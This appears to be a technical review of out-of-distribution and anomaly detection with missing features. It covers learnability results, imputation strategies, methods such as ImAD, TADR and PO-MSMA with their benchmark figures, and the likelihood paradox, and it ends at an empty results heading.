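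The main reply is *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), which distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability means that one sample size is enough for every pair of distributions in the set. Under the weaker, non-uniform definition, the algorithm eventually succeeds on each pair but may need far more data for some than for others. Several of the negative results become positive under this weaker definition.

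The clearest case is when ID and OOD inputs are separated by a known minimum distance τ. The learner accepts every point within τ of a training example and flags everything else. The accepted region contains no OOD inputs, and it grows to cover nearly all ID inputs as training examples accumulate. If the ID inputs also lie within a region of known maximum width, the learner can calculate in advance how many examples it needs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results without a minimum distance, if the distributions do not overlap and either the ID or the OOD density changes smoothly enough.

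They show that without some such assumption, non-overlap does not guarantee even non-uniform learnability, and they disprove a conjecture of Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. No learning rule can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) for every non-overlapping pair. When one input in a hundred is OOD (π = 0.01), this bound is 0.99%, just below the 1% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

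These theorems concern complete inputs, and their assumptions may fail when features are missing. Removing features never increases the distance between two inputs and can reduce it to zero. In the two-bit example, a minimum distance separates complete ID and OOD inputs, but they overlap entirely once either bit is removed. A guarantee based on τ therefore has to hold for the features the detector sees.

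### Do classifier-based detectors answer the wrong question?

Many detectors reuse a classifier trained on the in-distribution classes. Some measure how far the classifier's internal representation of an input is from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this approach is misconceived, because neither quantity is the probability that the input came from another distribution.

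A classifier's representation may omit the information needed to detect an out-of-distribution input. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tried to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the training representations vary, but the AUROC was only 0.537. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so its representations of the two almost completely overlapped.

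They estimated how much information about OOD status is in the representations of larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They did this by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD representations, which a real detector could not do. It still failed to separate the groups cleanly on difficult datasets, and some error remained even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but it is the error of a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might extract more information from the same representations.

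Their next experiment is close to a real version of the 100-feature example. They used OOD data to find the directions in the representation most useful for detection and discarded the rest. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for detecting one set of unfamiliar photographs made detection worse on sets of textures and of plants and animals. Someone who does not know which OOD inputs to expect therefore cannot tell which directions to keep.

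Detectors that rely on label uncertainty can reject ID inputs and accept OOD ones. A classifier may be unsure about a photograph that is clearly ID because it contains several objects and so can have more than one correct label. Li, Lu and colleagues found that label uncertainty distinguished such photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also label some OOD inputs confidently. Across 14 models, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of ID inputs also accepted more than 60% of OOD inputs on average.

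Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier helped only when the examples in it resembled the later OOD inputs. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, given cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", could recognise bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice. Modelling the ID density directly is not a general solution either, because a more accurate model can be worse at detecting OOD inputs. For ID data from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(2, 1), the true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ID mean far below 0 ranks inputs by x and reaches the optimal 0.92.

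The case against classifiers does not contradict Fang and colleagues, who say that their theory supports several detectors of this kind. Their theorems are about whether some algorithm could find a good detector within a class of networks. Li, Lu and colleagues study whether training a network to sort ID classes will find one, and their experiments give good reason to doubt that it will in general. These detectors do work on some benchmarks, as both groups accept, but they are unreliable.

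A classifier-based detector can lose information in two steps when it sees only part of an input. The policy leaves some features unmeasured, and the classifier then discards information that isn't needed to predict the label. By the data-processing inequality, no score computed from the classifier's representation can recover what either step removed.

### No fixed fraction of features is enough

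No fixed fraction of the features, such as half, is enough for reliable detection in general, even for the best detector. The table gives the AUROC of a likelihood-ratio detector that knows exactly how OOD inputs differ from ID inputs. The detector uses a random set of features, the same set for every input, and the AUROC is averaged over all such sets. In the first three rows, ID inputs have 100 independent features that follow N(0, 1). In the last row, the features are random bits, with an even number of ones in each ID input and an odd number in each OOD input.

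| How OOD inputs differ | 1 feature | 10 features | 50 features | 99 features | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature shifted by 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every feature shifted by 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One feature shifted by 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Odd number of ones instead of even | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the first row, a detector needs only one of the hundred features, while in the last row it learns nothing even from ninety-nine. The second and third rows have the same AUROC when the detector sees all the features, but when it sees only ten, a shift spread over the whole input is much easier to detect than one confined to a single feature.

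The third row also depends heavily on how the features are chosen. A policy designed for a shift in one known feature would measure that feature first and reach 0.98 with it alone. The same feature would give only 0.58 against the small shift in every feature, and 0.5 if the large shift were in a different feature. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly concludes that different assumptions about the OOD distribution lead to different choices of the quantities a detector computes from an input. A hospital that wants to know whether three tests are enough therefore has to specify which three, and which unfamiliar diseases it hopes to detect.

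## How do standard anomaly detectors cope with missing features?

Standard anomaly detectors require a value for every feature, so they cannot directly score a patient who has had only three of ten tests. Users have to fill in the missing values, average over the possible values, or train detectors that need fewer features. Anomaly detection is an older field related to OOD detection. Its training data usually have no labels and may contain a few anomalies, whereas most OOD detectors are trained only on ID inputs.

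When Dietterich and Zemicheal took up the problem in 2018, they found almost no published methods for it. They compared five strategies on three detectors:

- An isolation forest is a set of random decision trees. Each node splits the training examples on a random feature at a random threshold, until every example is alone. Unusual inputs separate from the rest after few splits, so a short average path gives a high score.
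- LODA combines a few randomly chosen features into one number and uses a histogram to estimate how common each value is. It averages the negative log density over 100 such histograms.
- EGMM is an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, each with three to five bell-shaped clusters. Its score is also an average negative log density.

### The ideal score and five substitutes

Their ideal is the detector's expected score given the observed features:

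A(x_o) = E[A(x) | x_o]

Here A(x) is the score of the complete input. Suppose a patient's missing enzyme test would come back normal 90% of the time, giving a score of 2, and high 10% of the time, giving a score of 12. The ideal score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. With many missing features there are too many combinations to average over, so practical strategies take a shortcut:

- **Mean imputation** fills each gap with the feature's overall average.
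- **Most-probable-value imputation** fills the gaps with the likeliest values given the observed ones. Dietterich and Zemicheal approximated this with mice, a program that repeatedly predicts each feature from the others by linear regression. They averaged 100 of its predictions for each gap.
- **Reduction** uses a detector trained only on the observed features. Training one for every possible mask is impractical, so they trained many small detectors on random subsets of features and averaged those that needed no missing value.
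- **Marginalization** starts from a density over all the features and integrates out the missing ones, which is easy for Gaussian mixtures.
- **Proportional distribution** works only for trees. When a node tests a missing feature, the input goes down both branches, and the tree averages the two path lengths in proportion to how many training examples went each way. If 80% went left, with six more steps to go, and 20% went right, with two more, the path length from that node is 1 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.2.

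Dietterich and Zemicheal constructed a dataset with two strongly correlated features to show why the choice of imputation method matters. In one ordinary input, the second feature is −3.2 and the first is missing. The first feature averages −1.20 over the whole dataset, but its most likely value when the second is −3.2 is −2.31. Mean imputation therefore produces the point (−1.20, −3.2), which lies in a nearly empty region, so a detector gives it a high anomaly score. The point (−2.31, −3.2) lies among the other data and gets a lower score.

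Mean imputation can make a slightly unusual patient look extreme. For example, two features might each follow N(0, 1) and have a correlation of 0.9. If a patient scores −2 on one and the other is missing, the most likely missing value is −1.8. Filling in that value gives a squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of 4, and 13.5% of complete ID inputs are farther away. Filling in the mean, 0, instead gives a squared distance of about 21, and only one complete ID input in 37,000 is farther away.

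Even the ideal score is not always the best one. Averaging the likelihood ratio over ID patients gives the best possible score for the observed features, but averaging other scores may not, because the resulting ranking depends on the score's scale. Suppose one patient's score would be 0 or 10 with equal probability, depending on a missing test, while another patient's score is 4 whatever the test shows. The first patient ranks higher, with an average of 5. Taking the square root of every score would not change the ranking of complete inputs, but the first patient would now average 1.6 and rank below the second, who would average 2.

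For a detector that uses negative log density, the ideal score has two parts:

E[−log p(x) | x_o] = −log p(x_o) + H(x_m | x_o)

Here x_m stands for the missing features, and H is their entropy given this patient's observed values. Marginalization keeps only the first part. If the features follow a single normal distribution, H is the same for every patient with the same mask, so marginalization and most-probable-value imputation both rank those patients exactly as the ideal does. With several clusters, H can differ between these patients, and the rankings can differ too.

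### What worked in 2018

Dietterich and Zemicheal first used four kinds of synthetic data, each with 3,000 examples, of which 10% were anomalies. The first had eight independent features, the second added five features of pure noise, and the third had correlated features. In the fourth, the normal examples formed three clusters, with the anomalies near the middle. They trained each detector on complete data, then deleted between 0 and 80% of the values at random and scored the same examples again.

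Their second set of experiments used 13 collections derived from the UCI repository, a public archive of datasets, with between 3 and 57 features each. From each collection they took 11 benchmark datasets of medium difficulty, so that the effect of missing values would be visible. They reported AUROC as a fraction of its value on complete inputs, so a detector whose AUROC falls from 0.8 to chance (0.5) scores 0.625.

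For the isolation forest, MICE and proportional distribution lost much less AUROC than the other strategies on the synthetic data. When the features were independent, all three methods other than reduction did about equally well, because the observed values then contain no information about the missing ones. On the clustered data, proportional distribution did best and mean imputation did very badly, because the overall mean was far from every cluster. MICE and proportional distribution were nearly tied on most of the UCI datasets, so Dietterich and Zemicheal recommended proportional distribution, which needs less computation.

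Mice was clearly the best choice for LODA. For EGMM, marginalization gave the best average results on the UCI collections once at least 40% of the values were missing. This surprised Dietterich and Zemicheal because marginalization does not compute their ideal score, but the formula above suggests why it can come close. On the synthetic data, its advantage came mostly from the clustered examples, and mean imputation did slightly better on the other three kinds. Dietterich and Zemicheal recommended trying mice first for a new detector.

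Reduction usually did worst on the UCI collections, even with only 10% of the values missing. Each small detector used √d of the d features and was left out of the average if any of them was missing. With nine features, there are 84 groups of three. One missing feature leaves 56 of them usable, five leave four, and seven leave none. With no usable groups, the ensemble cannot distinguish between inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5. Each remaining detector also uses only a few features, so it can miss unusual combinations. Reduction did well on a few collections, including one on letter recognition.

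Later experiments confirm that mean imputation can reduce detection accuracy. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in The Presence of Missing Values*, Xiao and Fan tested an isolation forest on KDD, a dataset of network connections. With mean imputation, its AUROC was 0.747 when 20% of the values were missing and 0.574 when 50% were missing. With MissForest, which predicts missing values using random forests, the AUROC was 0.949 and 0.934, respectively.

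### Comparing patients with different numbers of results

Dietterich and Zemicheal warned that marginalization needs a correction before practical use, because densities over different numbers of features are not comparable. Their experiments avoided the problem because every test input was missing nearly the same number of features.

They described densities over fewer features as higher, other things being equal, but whether they are higher depends on the units. Each result distributed as N(0, 1) adds about 1.4 to the negative log density on average. If the laboratory changed its units so that the standard deviation was 0.1, each result would instead subtract about 0.9, and using the same threshold for all patients would flag those with few results too often instead of too rarely.

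Their remedy is to replace the density with a tail probability, the chance that a random input has a density no higher than this one's:

T(x_o) = P(p(X_o) ≤ p(x_o))

Here X_o is a random draw of the same features from the model. A small T means the input is unusual for its mask. In the earlier example, a patient with three results far from the mean scored 8.8, while ID patients with ten results averaged 14.2. The tail probability is 0.7% for the three results and 44% for ten results with an average score, so the patient with three strange results now ranks as more unusual.

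This is the same conversion as ranking each score among ID inputs with the same mask, but it uses a model instead of real patients. A hospital with a Gaussian mixture can simulate a million patients for a mask it has never seen. But if the mixture fits the tails poorly, the false-alarm rate will be wrong. Dietterich and Zemicheal proposed the correction without testing it.

The ideal score would solve only part of the problem. It would add the expected contribution of the seven missing results, about 9.9, to the patient's score of 8.8. The total, about 18.7, is above the ID average of 14.2. But ID scores would vary less when more features are missing, so one threshold would produce different false-alarm rates for different masks.

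### When imputation hides an anomaly

In the 2018 experiments, the imputer mice learned its regressions from the test set, which included the anomalies. Imputers rarely have this advantage in OOD detection, where they usually learn from ID inputs only. When such an imputer receives an OOD input, it fills the gaps with values typical of ID inputs. In 2024, Xiao and Fan argued that this effect, which they call imputation bias, makes anomalies look normal and lowers the detection rate.

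Filling in a normal value for a missing feature sometimes does no additional harm. If a new disease shows only in an enzyme that nobody measured, a detector could not have found it from the other measurements.

Imputation can also hide evidence in the observed features. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the patient's first result is −2, and only 4.6% of ID patients have a first result at least that extreme. Once the missing result is filled in with its most probable value, 13.5% of ID patients with complete results are at least as far from the centre as this patient. A threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate on complete inputs would therefore not flag the patient, although a threshold set for the one observed feature would. Computing tail probabilities separately for each mask corrects this error.

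No choice of threshold helps if the imputer also changes the observed values. Suppose three blood values are always nearly equal in ID patients, and a new patient has values of 3 and 0, with the third missing. A network trained to output typical patients might return 1.5 for all three. That is a plausible value for the missing one, but replacing the 3 and the 0 removes the difference that made the patient unusual.

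Xiao and Fan found that detectors caught fewer anomalies on imputed data than on complete data. That comparison does not isolate the bias, because deleting features also removes information. Comparing imputers on inputs with the same share of missing values gives better evidence. With 20% of the KDD values missing, a neural detector called NeuTraL AD had an AUROC of 0.966 after mean imputation and 0.940 after MissForest, a more sophisticated imputer. With 50% missing, it had 0.874 after mean imputation and 0.927 after MissForest. More accurate imputation seems to help when many values are missing, but it can conceal anomalies when fewer are.

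Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, attributes the same weakness to several earlier systems that imputed missing values before detecting anomalies. Fan, who also helped develop ImAD, describes a newer alternative for time series that uses the imputer as the detector. It hides different random parts of a series, fills them in each time, and treats inconsistent filled-in values as a sign of an anomaly.

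### Training on invented anomalies

Xiao and Fan's ImAD trains imputation and detection together, using artificial anomalies for both. The only data it needs are incomplete ID inputs. Its imputer fills in the missing features, and a second network, the projector, maps the completed input to a point in a latent space, where similar inputs should lie close together. Training pushes the points for ID inputs into a ball around the origin. A third network, the reconstructor, learns to turn these points back into features.

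To make an artificial anomaly, ImAD picks a point in a shell just outside the ball, and the reconstructor turns it into a complete set of features that resembles an ID input but doesn't quite match one. ImAD then deletes some of those features and trains the imputer and projector to map the incomplete anomaly back to its starting point in the shell. This discourages the imputer from making every input look normal. The OOD score of a new input is the distance of its projection from the origin, and ImAD flags the input if the projection lies outside the ball.

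Xiao and Fan compared ImAD with combinations of separate imputers and detectors on 11 datasets. They deleted values from seven of the datasets, and the other four already had missing values. The table gives AUROC for eight of the datasets, with the strongest conventional combination for each. The last column shows ImAD trained without artificial anomalies.

| Dataset | Values missing | ImAD | Best separate imputer and detector | ImAD without artificial anomalies |
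|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 20% | 0.765 | 0.644 | 0.653 |
| Adult | 50% | 0.712 | 0.654 | 0.682 |
| KDD (network connections) | 20% | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.960 |
| KDD | 50% | 0.908 | 0.934 | 0.915 |
| Arrhythmia (heart recordings) | 20% | 0.822 | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| Arrhythmia | 50% | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.790 |
| Speech (accents) | 20% | 0.619 | 0.604 | 0.532 |
| Speech | 50% | 0.587 | 0.572 | 0.473 |
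| Titanic (passengers) | 11%, natural | 0.821 | 0.797 | 0.761 |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 82%, natural | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.606 |
| Bladder (cells) | 87%, natural | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Seq2-Heart (cells) | 89%, natural | 0.966 | 0.953 | 0.952 |

ImAD's margin is large only on the Adult data, and with half the values missing it loses to a conventional combination of imputer and detector on KDD and Arrhythmia. But comparing it with the best combination puts ImAD at a disadvantage, because nobody would know that combination in advance. With half of KDD missing, MissForest imputation gave an AUROC of 0.934 with an isolation forest but only 0.608 with another detector, DPAD.

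The cell datasets are a weaker test than their high missing rates suggest. The strongest conventional method on both filled the gaps with zeros and then applied DPAD. In gene-expression data, a gap often means the instrument did not detect a molecule, so the pattern of gaps may differ between cell types. Filling with zeros preserves that pattern, but a better imputer may remove it.

Artificial anomalies raised AUROC in most cases, by as much as 0.11 on Speech and Adult, but slightly lowered it on KDD with half the values missing. It is less clear that they helped by reducing imputation bias, because they train the projector as well as the imputer, and the gain could come from a better boundary around the ID inputs. Xiao and Fan partly separated the two effects by adding ImAD's artificial anomalies to the training data of conventional imputers. With an isolation forest as the detector, AUROC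 changed by less than 0.01 on Titanic and rose from about 0.45 to 0.50 on Bladder, which is no better than chance.

ImAD's theoretical guarantees also don't show how often it will raise a false alarm. They limit the probability that the average score of ID inputs falls outside the ball, but individual patients can score far above the average.

ImAD's accuracy also depends on how it deletes features from its artificial anomalies. When the real gaps in the Adult data depended on observed values, ImAD reached an AUROC of 0.746 by deleting features in the same way, but only 0.657 by deleting them completely at random. Gaps also depend on observed values in active feature acquisition, where earlier results determine the next test. A hospital could let its acquisition policy choose which features to keep for each artificial patient, since the reconstructor supplies complete results, but Xiao and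 Fan did not test masks from such a policy.

### Later tests on networks of records

*Towards Multiple Missing Values-resistant Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to graphs, which consist of records and the links between them. Its method, M²V-UGAD, handles missing links as well as missing features. It first imputes the two separately, so that errors in one do not spread to the other, then combines them in a latent space with artificial anomalies in a shell around the ID records.

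With 30% of both features and links missing, M²V-UGAD had a higher AUROC than all 25 combinations of imputer and detector on six of seven graphs. On Cora, a graph of scientific papers, it reached 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best alternative. Its AUROC was still 0.92 with half the data missing. Removing the artificial anomalies lowered AUROC by roughly 10 to 35% on the four graphs where Chen and colleagues tried it.

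The largest improvements were on graphs into which the researchers had inserted anomalies by rewiring links or swapping features. On the three graphs with natural anomalies, M²V-UGAD scored 0.03 and 0.02 higher on two and 0.07 lower on the third. One of the two gains was on a graph with only six anomalies. The evidence for using artificial anomalies is therefore much stronger when the test anomalies are also artificial.

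Zhou, Huang and colleagues reported in *GAD in the Wild* (May 2026) that some detectors improved when features were missing. On a graph of credit-card users, the AUROC of a detector called AHFAN rose from 0.759 on complete data to 0.991 with half the features missing. They suggest that removing uninformative features made detectors rely more on the graph's links. That is possible, since extra features can worsen a detector's performance in practice, but the paper's method of filling in missing values offers a simpler explanation.

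They say they filled each gap with the mean or median of the record's "category", or with the mean of neighbours in the same category. They also created gaps separately for normal and anomalous records. If the categories are these two groups, the filled values depend on whether the record is normal or anomalous, which is what the detector is supposed to work out. For example, if a feature averages 0 in normal records and 0.3 in anomalies, every filled value for that feature is exactly 0 or 0.3, and a single gap can be enough to identify the group. More gaps would then make detection easier, as they did for AHFAN, whose AUROC rose at every step from 10% to 50% missing.

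Other detectors got worse. DOMINANT, which flags records that it reconstructs badly, fell from 0.643 on the complete credit graph to 0.425 with 10% of the features missing and mean imputation, then stayed almost constant up to 50%. A gradual loss of information would not normally cause a sudden drop and then a plateau, so the imputation itself is a likely cause here too. Zhou and colleagues rightly recommend testing several imputation methods, but the improvements they found are poor evidence that missing features help detection.

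### Sensors that drop out

In 2018, Dietterich and Zemicheal concluded that methods for handling missing values "never hurt performance". Park, Yun and colleagues (October 2026) give a counterexample from sensor data in *Don't Just Impute, Detect*. They deleted 40% of the readings from a computer server in continuous blocks, as a network failure might, and compared several imputers with passing the incomplete data directly to the detector.

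With an imputer called TIMBA, the detector caught 82.2% of the anomalous readings, but its precision was only 0.332, so about two in three alarms were false. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was lower than with no imputation. Park and colleagues attribute the false alarms to abrupt edges where the filled blocks met the real readings. They use "imputation bias" to refer to both this problem and hidden anomalies.

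Two other conventional imputers, CSDI and iTransformer, improved F1 substantially. When an anomalous reading was missing from 25 to 50% of the overlapping time windows containing it, the detector caught it 34% of the time without imputation and 74% of the time with CSDI. False alarms rose from 2.7% to 5.6% of normal readings. An imputer trained only on reconstruction can thus recover many anomalies, so the 2024 case against separate imputation looks too general.

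Park and colleagues' own method, TADR, uses the detector to train the imputer. The imputer learns to keep the detector's score on normal data close to what it would be without gaps, and to raise the score on data with an artificial disturbance. TADR caught 78% of the same group of anomalous readings with 3.7% false alarms, and on this server it improved F1 by 0.338 over no imputation.

TADR's advantage over ordinary imputation almost disappeared when it was tested on all the servers in the dataset. TADR raised F1 by 0.090 to 0.108, depending on how much data was missing, while CSDI raised it by 0.087 to 0.093. On two spacecraft datasets, where most channels record commands rather than measurements, TADR did worse than no imputation. It also didn't help on another server dataset, where the detector already caught 88% of anomalous readings despite the gaps.

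The benefit shrank as fewer other sensors were working. On the single server, the gain in F1 fell from 0.356 with all 38 channels to 0.168 with six and 0.041 with one, and the gains with three channels or fewer were not statistically significant. Similarly, three test results from a patient may be too few to estimate the missing ones well.

When Park and colleagues cut TADR's sampling from ten steps to two, reconstruction also worsened much more than detection. The error on readings that had never been missing rose about thirtyfold, but F1 fell only from 0.747 to 0.695. These F1 values use the best threshold for each test, which someone deploying the system would not know in advance.

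Park and colleagues deleted different blocks from each window in the single-server test, so every anomalous reading was visible in at least a quarter of the windows that contained it. TADR was therefore recovering anomalies that the detector had partly seen. The researchers make no claim about anomalies that never appear in the observed data, as when a patient's only abnormal result would have come from a test that nobody ordered.

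## How does a detector built for any subset of features work?

PO-MSMA, the detector that Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores any observed subset of features with one trained model, without filling in the missing values. It measures how steeply the density of ID data changes around an input, at ten levels of blur, and checks whether these measurements are typical of ID inputs with the same mask. Flagging inputs with a low density under a generative model is simpler, but it fails badly on images.

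### Why low likelihood is a poor test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing. They measured how many bits per pixel it needed to encode new images, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Glow needed 2.96 bits for unseen clothing but only 1.83 for MNIST digits, even though its training data contained no digits. The difference is about 880 bits over 784 pixels, so a typical digit had a likelihood about 2^880 times that of a typical piece of clothing.

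After training on CIFAR-10, Glow also gave SVHN house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. Two other kinds of generative model did the same. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the effect was present throughout training.

*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) lists an AUROC of 8.9% for likelihood on the clothing and digits, far below chance. Reversing the ranking would give 91.1% on this pair, but it would fail for a Glow model trained on SVHN, which does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

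Even a perfect model can assign higher density to OOD inputs than to ID inputs. Suppose ID inputs have 100 independent features that follow N(0, 1), and OOD inputs have the same means but half the standard deviation. The squared distance from the centre averages 100 for ID inputs and 25 for OOD inputs. The model's density is highest at the centre, so nearly every OOD input has a higher density than nearly every ID input. Nalisnick and colleagues similarly explain their results for a restricted version of Glow, using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log density.

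Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, ask why these models never generate the OOD images to which they assign high likelihoods. Their answer is that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. For example, a density of 1,000 over an interval one millionth wide gives a probability of only 0.1%. They therefore combine the likelihood with an estimate of how many directions the data can vary in near the input.

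Researchers have not agreed on one cause, and *Resultant* (2024) calls the question unresolved. The problem may matter less for tabular data, such as a hospital's test results, than for images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work on why the effect rarely appears in tabular data.

### Checking whether an input is typical

In the example with 100 features, the OOD inputs are easy to detect because they are unusually close to the centre. The squared distances of ID inputs have a standard deviation of about 14, so a squared distance of 25 is more than five standard deviations below their average. A detector that flags both unusually high and unusually low densities would have an AUROC of almost exactly 1.

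*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method called DoSE. DoSE computes a few summary statistics of each training input, such as its log likelihood under a generative model, and fits a second density model to those statistics. It treats a new input as suspicious if its statistics have low density under this second model. The name comes from physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of a quantity such as energy.

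The second density is much easier to fit than the first because it covers a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Morningstar and colleagues used several statistics because they could not tell in advance which would be most informative. DoSE can judge one patient at a time, whereas an earlier test of typicality, also by Nalisnick and others, judged a whole batch of inputs at once and worked poorly on single ones.

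### Ten gradients instead of one density

Multiscale score matching analysis (MSMA), a method by Mahmood and colleagues, uses this approach with different statistics, derived from the gradient of the log density, ∇ log p(x). This gradient has one slope for each feature and points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Statisticians call it the score, but it is not an OOD score. For a single feature that follows N(0, 1), the gradient at x is −x, so a patient with a value of 3 has a gradient of −3, which points towards the centre and has a norm, or length, of 3.

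A long gradient often indicates an unusual input, but some unusual inputs have short gradients. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this with data concentrated around 10 and a tiny second cluster around 50, which they treat as outliers. The density is flat at the centre of each cluster, so the gradient is close to zero at both.

Adding random noise to the data blurs the density. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 leaves the small cluster too isolated for the blurring to help, but at 20 the main cluster's blurred density extends to the small cluster and makes the gradient there large. That much noise also hides outliers close to the main cluster, so no single noise level works for every outlier.

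MSMA therefore uses ten noise levels, from 1 down to 0.01, for pixel values between 0 and 1. One network estimates the gradient at every level, and the norms of these ten gradients are the summary statistics. On FashionMNIST, the norms at the lowest noise level were about the same for digits as for clothing, but the ten norms together separated them better. On CIFAR-10, detection was worse with one or three levels than with ten, and using 15 or 20 gave little further improvement.

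The method also worked on brain scans, with ID scans from children aged 9 to 11. The AUROC was 99.9% for scans of one-year-olds and 95.0% for six-year-olds, whose brains look more like those in the training data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID scans, the detector still accepted 30.5% of the six-year-olds' scans.

Reducing each gradient to its norm discards its direction, which can be needed to detect an out-of-distribution input. In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, flipping the sign of one of two independent N(0, 1) features made a detector based on log density useless. MSMA would miss the flip too, because the gradient of the blurred log density at noise level σ is −x/(1 + σ²), so all ten norms stay the same.

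### Training one network on random masks

MSMA needs every feature. PO-MSMA, the partially observed version, adds the mask at each stage:

1. Take a complete ID training input x and choose a mask m at random.
2. Add normal noise with standard deviation σ_i to x, which gives a noisy input x̃, and replace its unobserved features with zeros.
3. Give the result, the mask and the noise level to one network, and train it to estimate the gradient for the observed features.
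4. After training, run the network on each masked input at all ten noise levels, without adding noise, and compute the norm over the observed features each time. This gives ten numbers, s₁ to s₁₀.
5. Fit a density p(s₁, …, s₁₀ | m) to the norms of ID inputs, with the mask as an extra input.

The OOD score of a new input is then −log p(s₁, …, s₁₀ | m). Li and colleagues model this density one norm at a time, conditioning each on the mask and the norms before it.

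Training the network in step 3 means making this loss small:

(1/10) Σᵢ (σᵢ²/2) E ‖ m ⊙ g(m ⊙ x̃, m, σᵢ) + m ⊙ (x̃ − x)/σᵢ² ‖²

Here g is the network's estimate of the gradient, and E is an average over training inputs, noise and random masks. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so multiplying by m sets the unobserved entries to zero. The network's outputs for those entries therefore don't affect the loss.

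The loss is smallest when g is close to −(x̃ − x)/σᵢ², which points from the noisy input back to the original. If a pixel's value is 0.50 and noise with σ = 0.1 changes it to 0.55, the target is −0.05/0.01 = −5. The network receives only the noisy values, so it cannot determine the exact target. The squared error therefore pushes its output towards the average target over all the ID inputs that could have produced those values. By Tweedie's identity, this average equals the gradient of the blurred log density, so the network learns the gradient without computing a density.

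The factor σᵢ²/2 keeps the lowest noise levels from dominating. The target for each feature has a typical size of 1/σᵢ, so its square is about 10,000 when σᵢ is 0.01 and about 1 when σᵢ is 1. Multiplying by σᵢ² makes the levels comparable.

Because the network receives only the observed features, it learns the gradient of their density, with the missing features averaged out. A network trained on complete inputs would give a different answer if the gaps were filled with zeros. In the earlier example, two features had a correlation of 0.9, and the patient had a value of −2 on the first and no result for the second. The correct gradient for the first feature is 2, ignoring blur. With a zero in the gap, the complete model would return about 10.5, because the zero makes the patient look far more extreme.

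In *Score Matching with Missing Data*, Givens, Liu and Reeve (2025) formally define this "marginal score" and point out that deriving it from a model of complete inputs usually requires an integral that is too difficult to compute. PO-MSMA avoids the integral by training the network to output the marginal score directly, but it needs complete training inputs from which to hide features, and few hospitals have given every patient every test. Givens and colleagues learn the gradient for complete inputs from incomplete training data, mainly under the assumption that values are missing completely at random.

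### Why the detector needs the mask

The norm of the gradient depends on how many features are observed. If the k observed features are independent and follow N(0, 1), the norm at noise level σ is about √k/(1 + σ²). With very little noise, the norm is about 5 for 25 features and 10 for 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 for both. A density fitted only to inputs with 100 features would flag almost every ordinary input with 25, because a norm of 5 is about seven standard deviations below the norm of 10 it was fitted to.

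Fitting one density to inputs with many different masks, without conditioning on the mask, causes the opposite mistake. A norm of 10 would look ordinary because it is common among inputs with 100 features, but for an input with 25 features it means the values are typically twice as far from the centre as they should be.

The density has to depend on the whole mask, not just the number of observed features, because the norm depends on which features are observed. At the lowest noise level, for example, a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a gradient about ten times as large as one with a standard deviation of 1.

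A separate detector for each mask would solve this, but there are too many masks. A common recommendation, according to *Missing Data in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2025), is to add the mask as an input. One model can then apply what it learns from one mask to others. Li and colleagues suggest this sharing might even make PO-MSMA better than separate networks, but they left the comparison for later work.

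OOD scores can be on different scales for different masks, even though the density is conditioned on the mask. If all ten norms vary twice as much among ID inputs under one mask as under another, and the distributions otherwise have the same shape, the average OOD score is higher under the first mask by 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. The tail probability that Dietterich and Zemicheal proposed would correct for this. Estimating it would take little computation, because thousands of sets of ten norms can be sampled from the fitted density for any mask, but Li and colleagues use the density directly.

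The random masks used in training also differ from those an acquisition policy produces. Suppose a blood value and an MRI measurement are independent and follow N(0, 1). A detector flags norms above a threshold that only 5% of ID patients would exceed if doctors chose patients for the MRI at random. If doctors instead give the MRI only to patients with a blood value above 2, about 53% of the ID patients who receive it exceed the threshold. The mask is the same in both cases, so conditioning on it doesn't help. Someone deploying the detector could refit the density in step 5 to ID inputs with masks chosen by the policy, without retraining the gradient network.

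### Results on complete images

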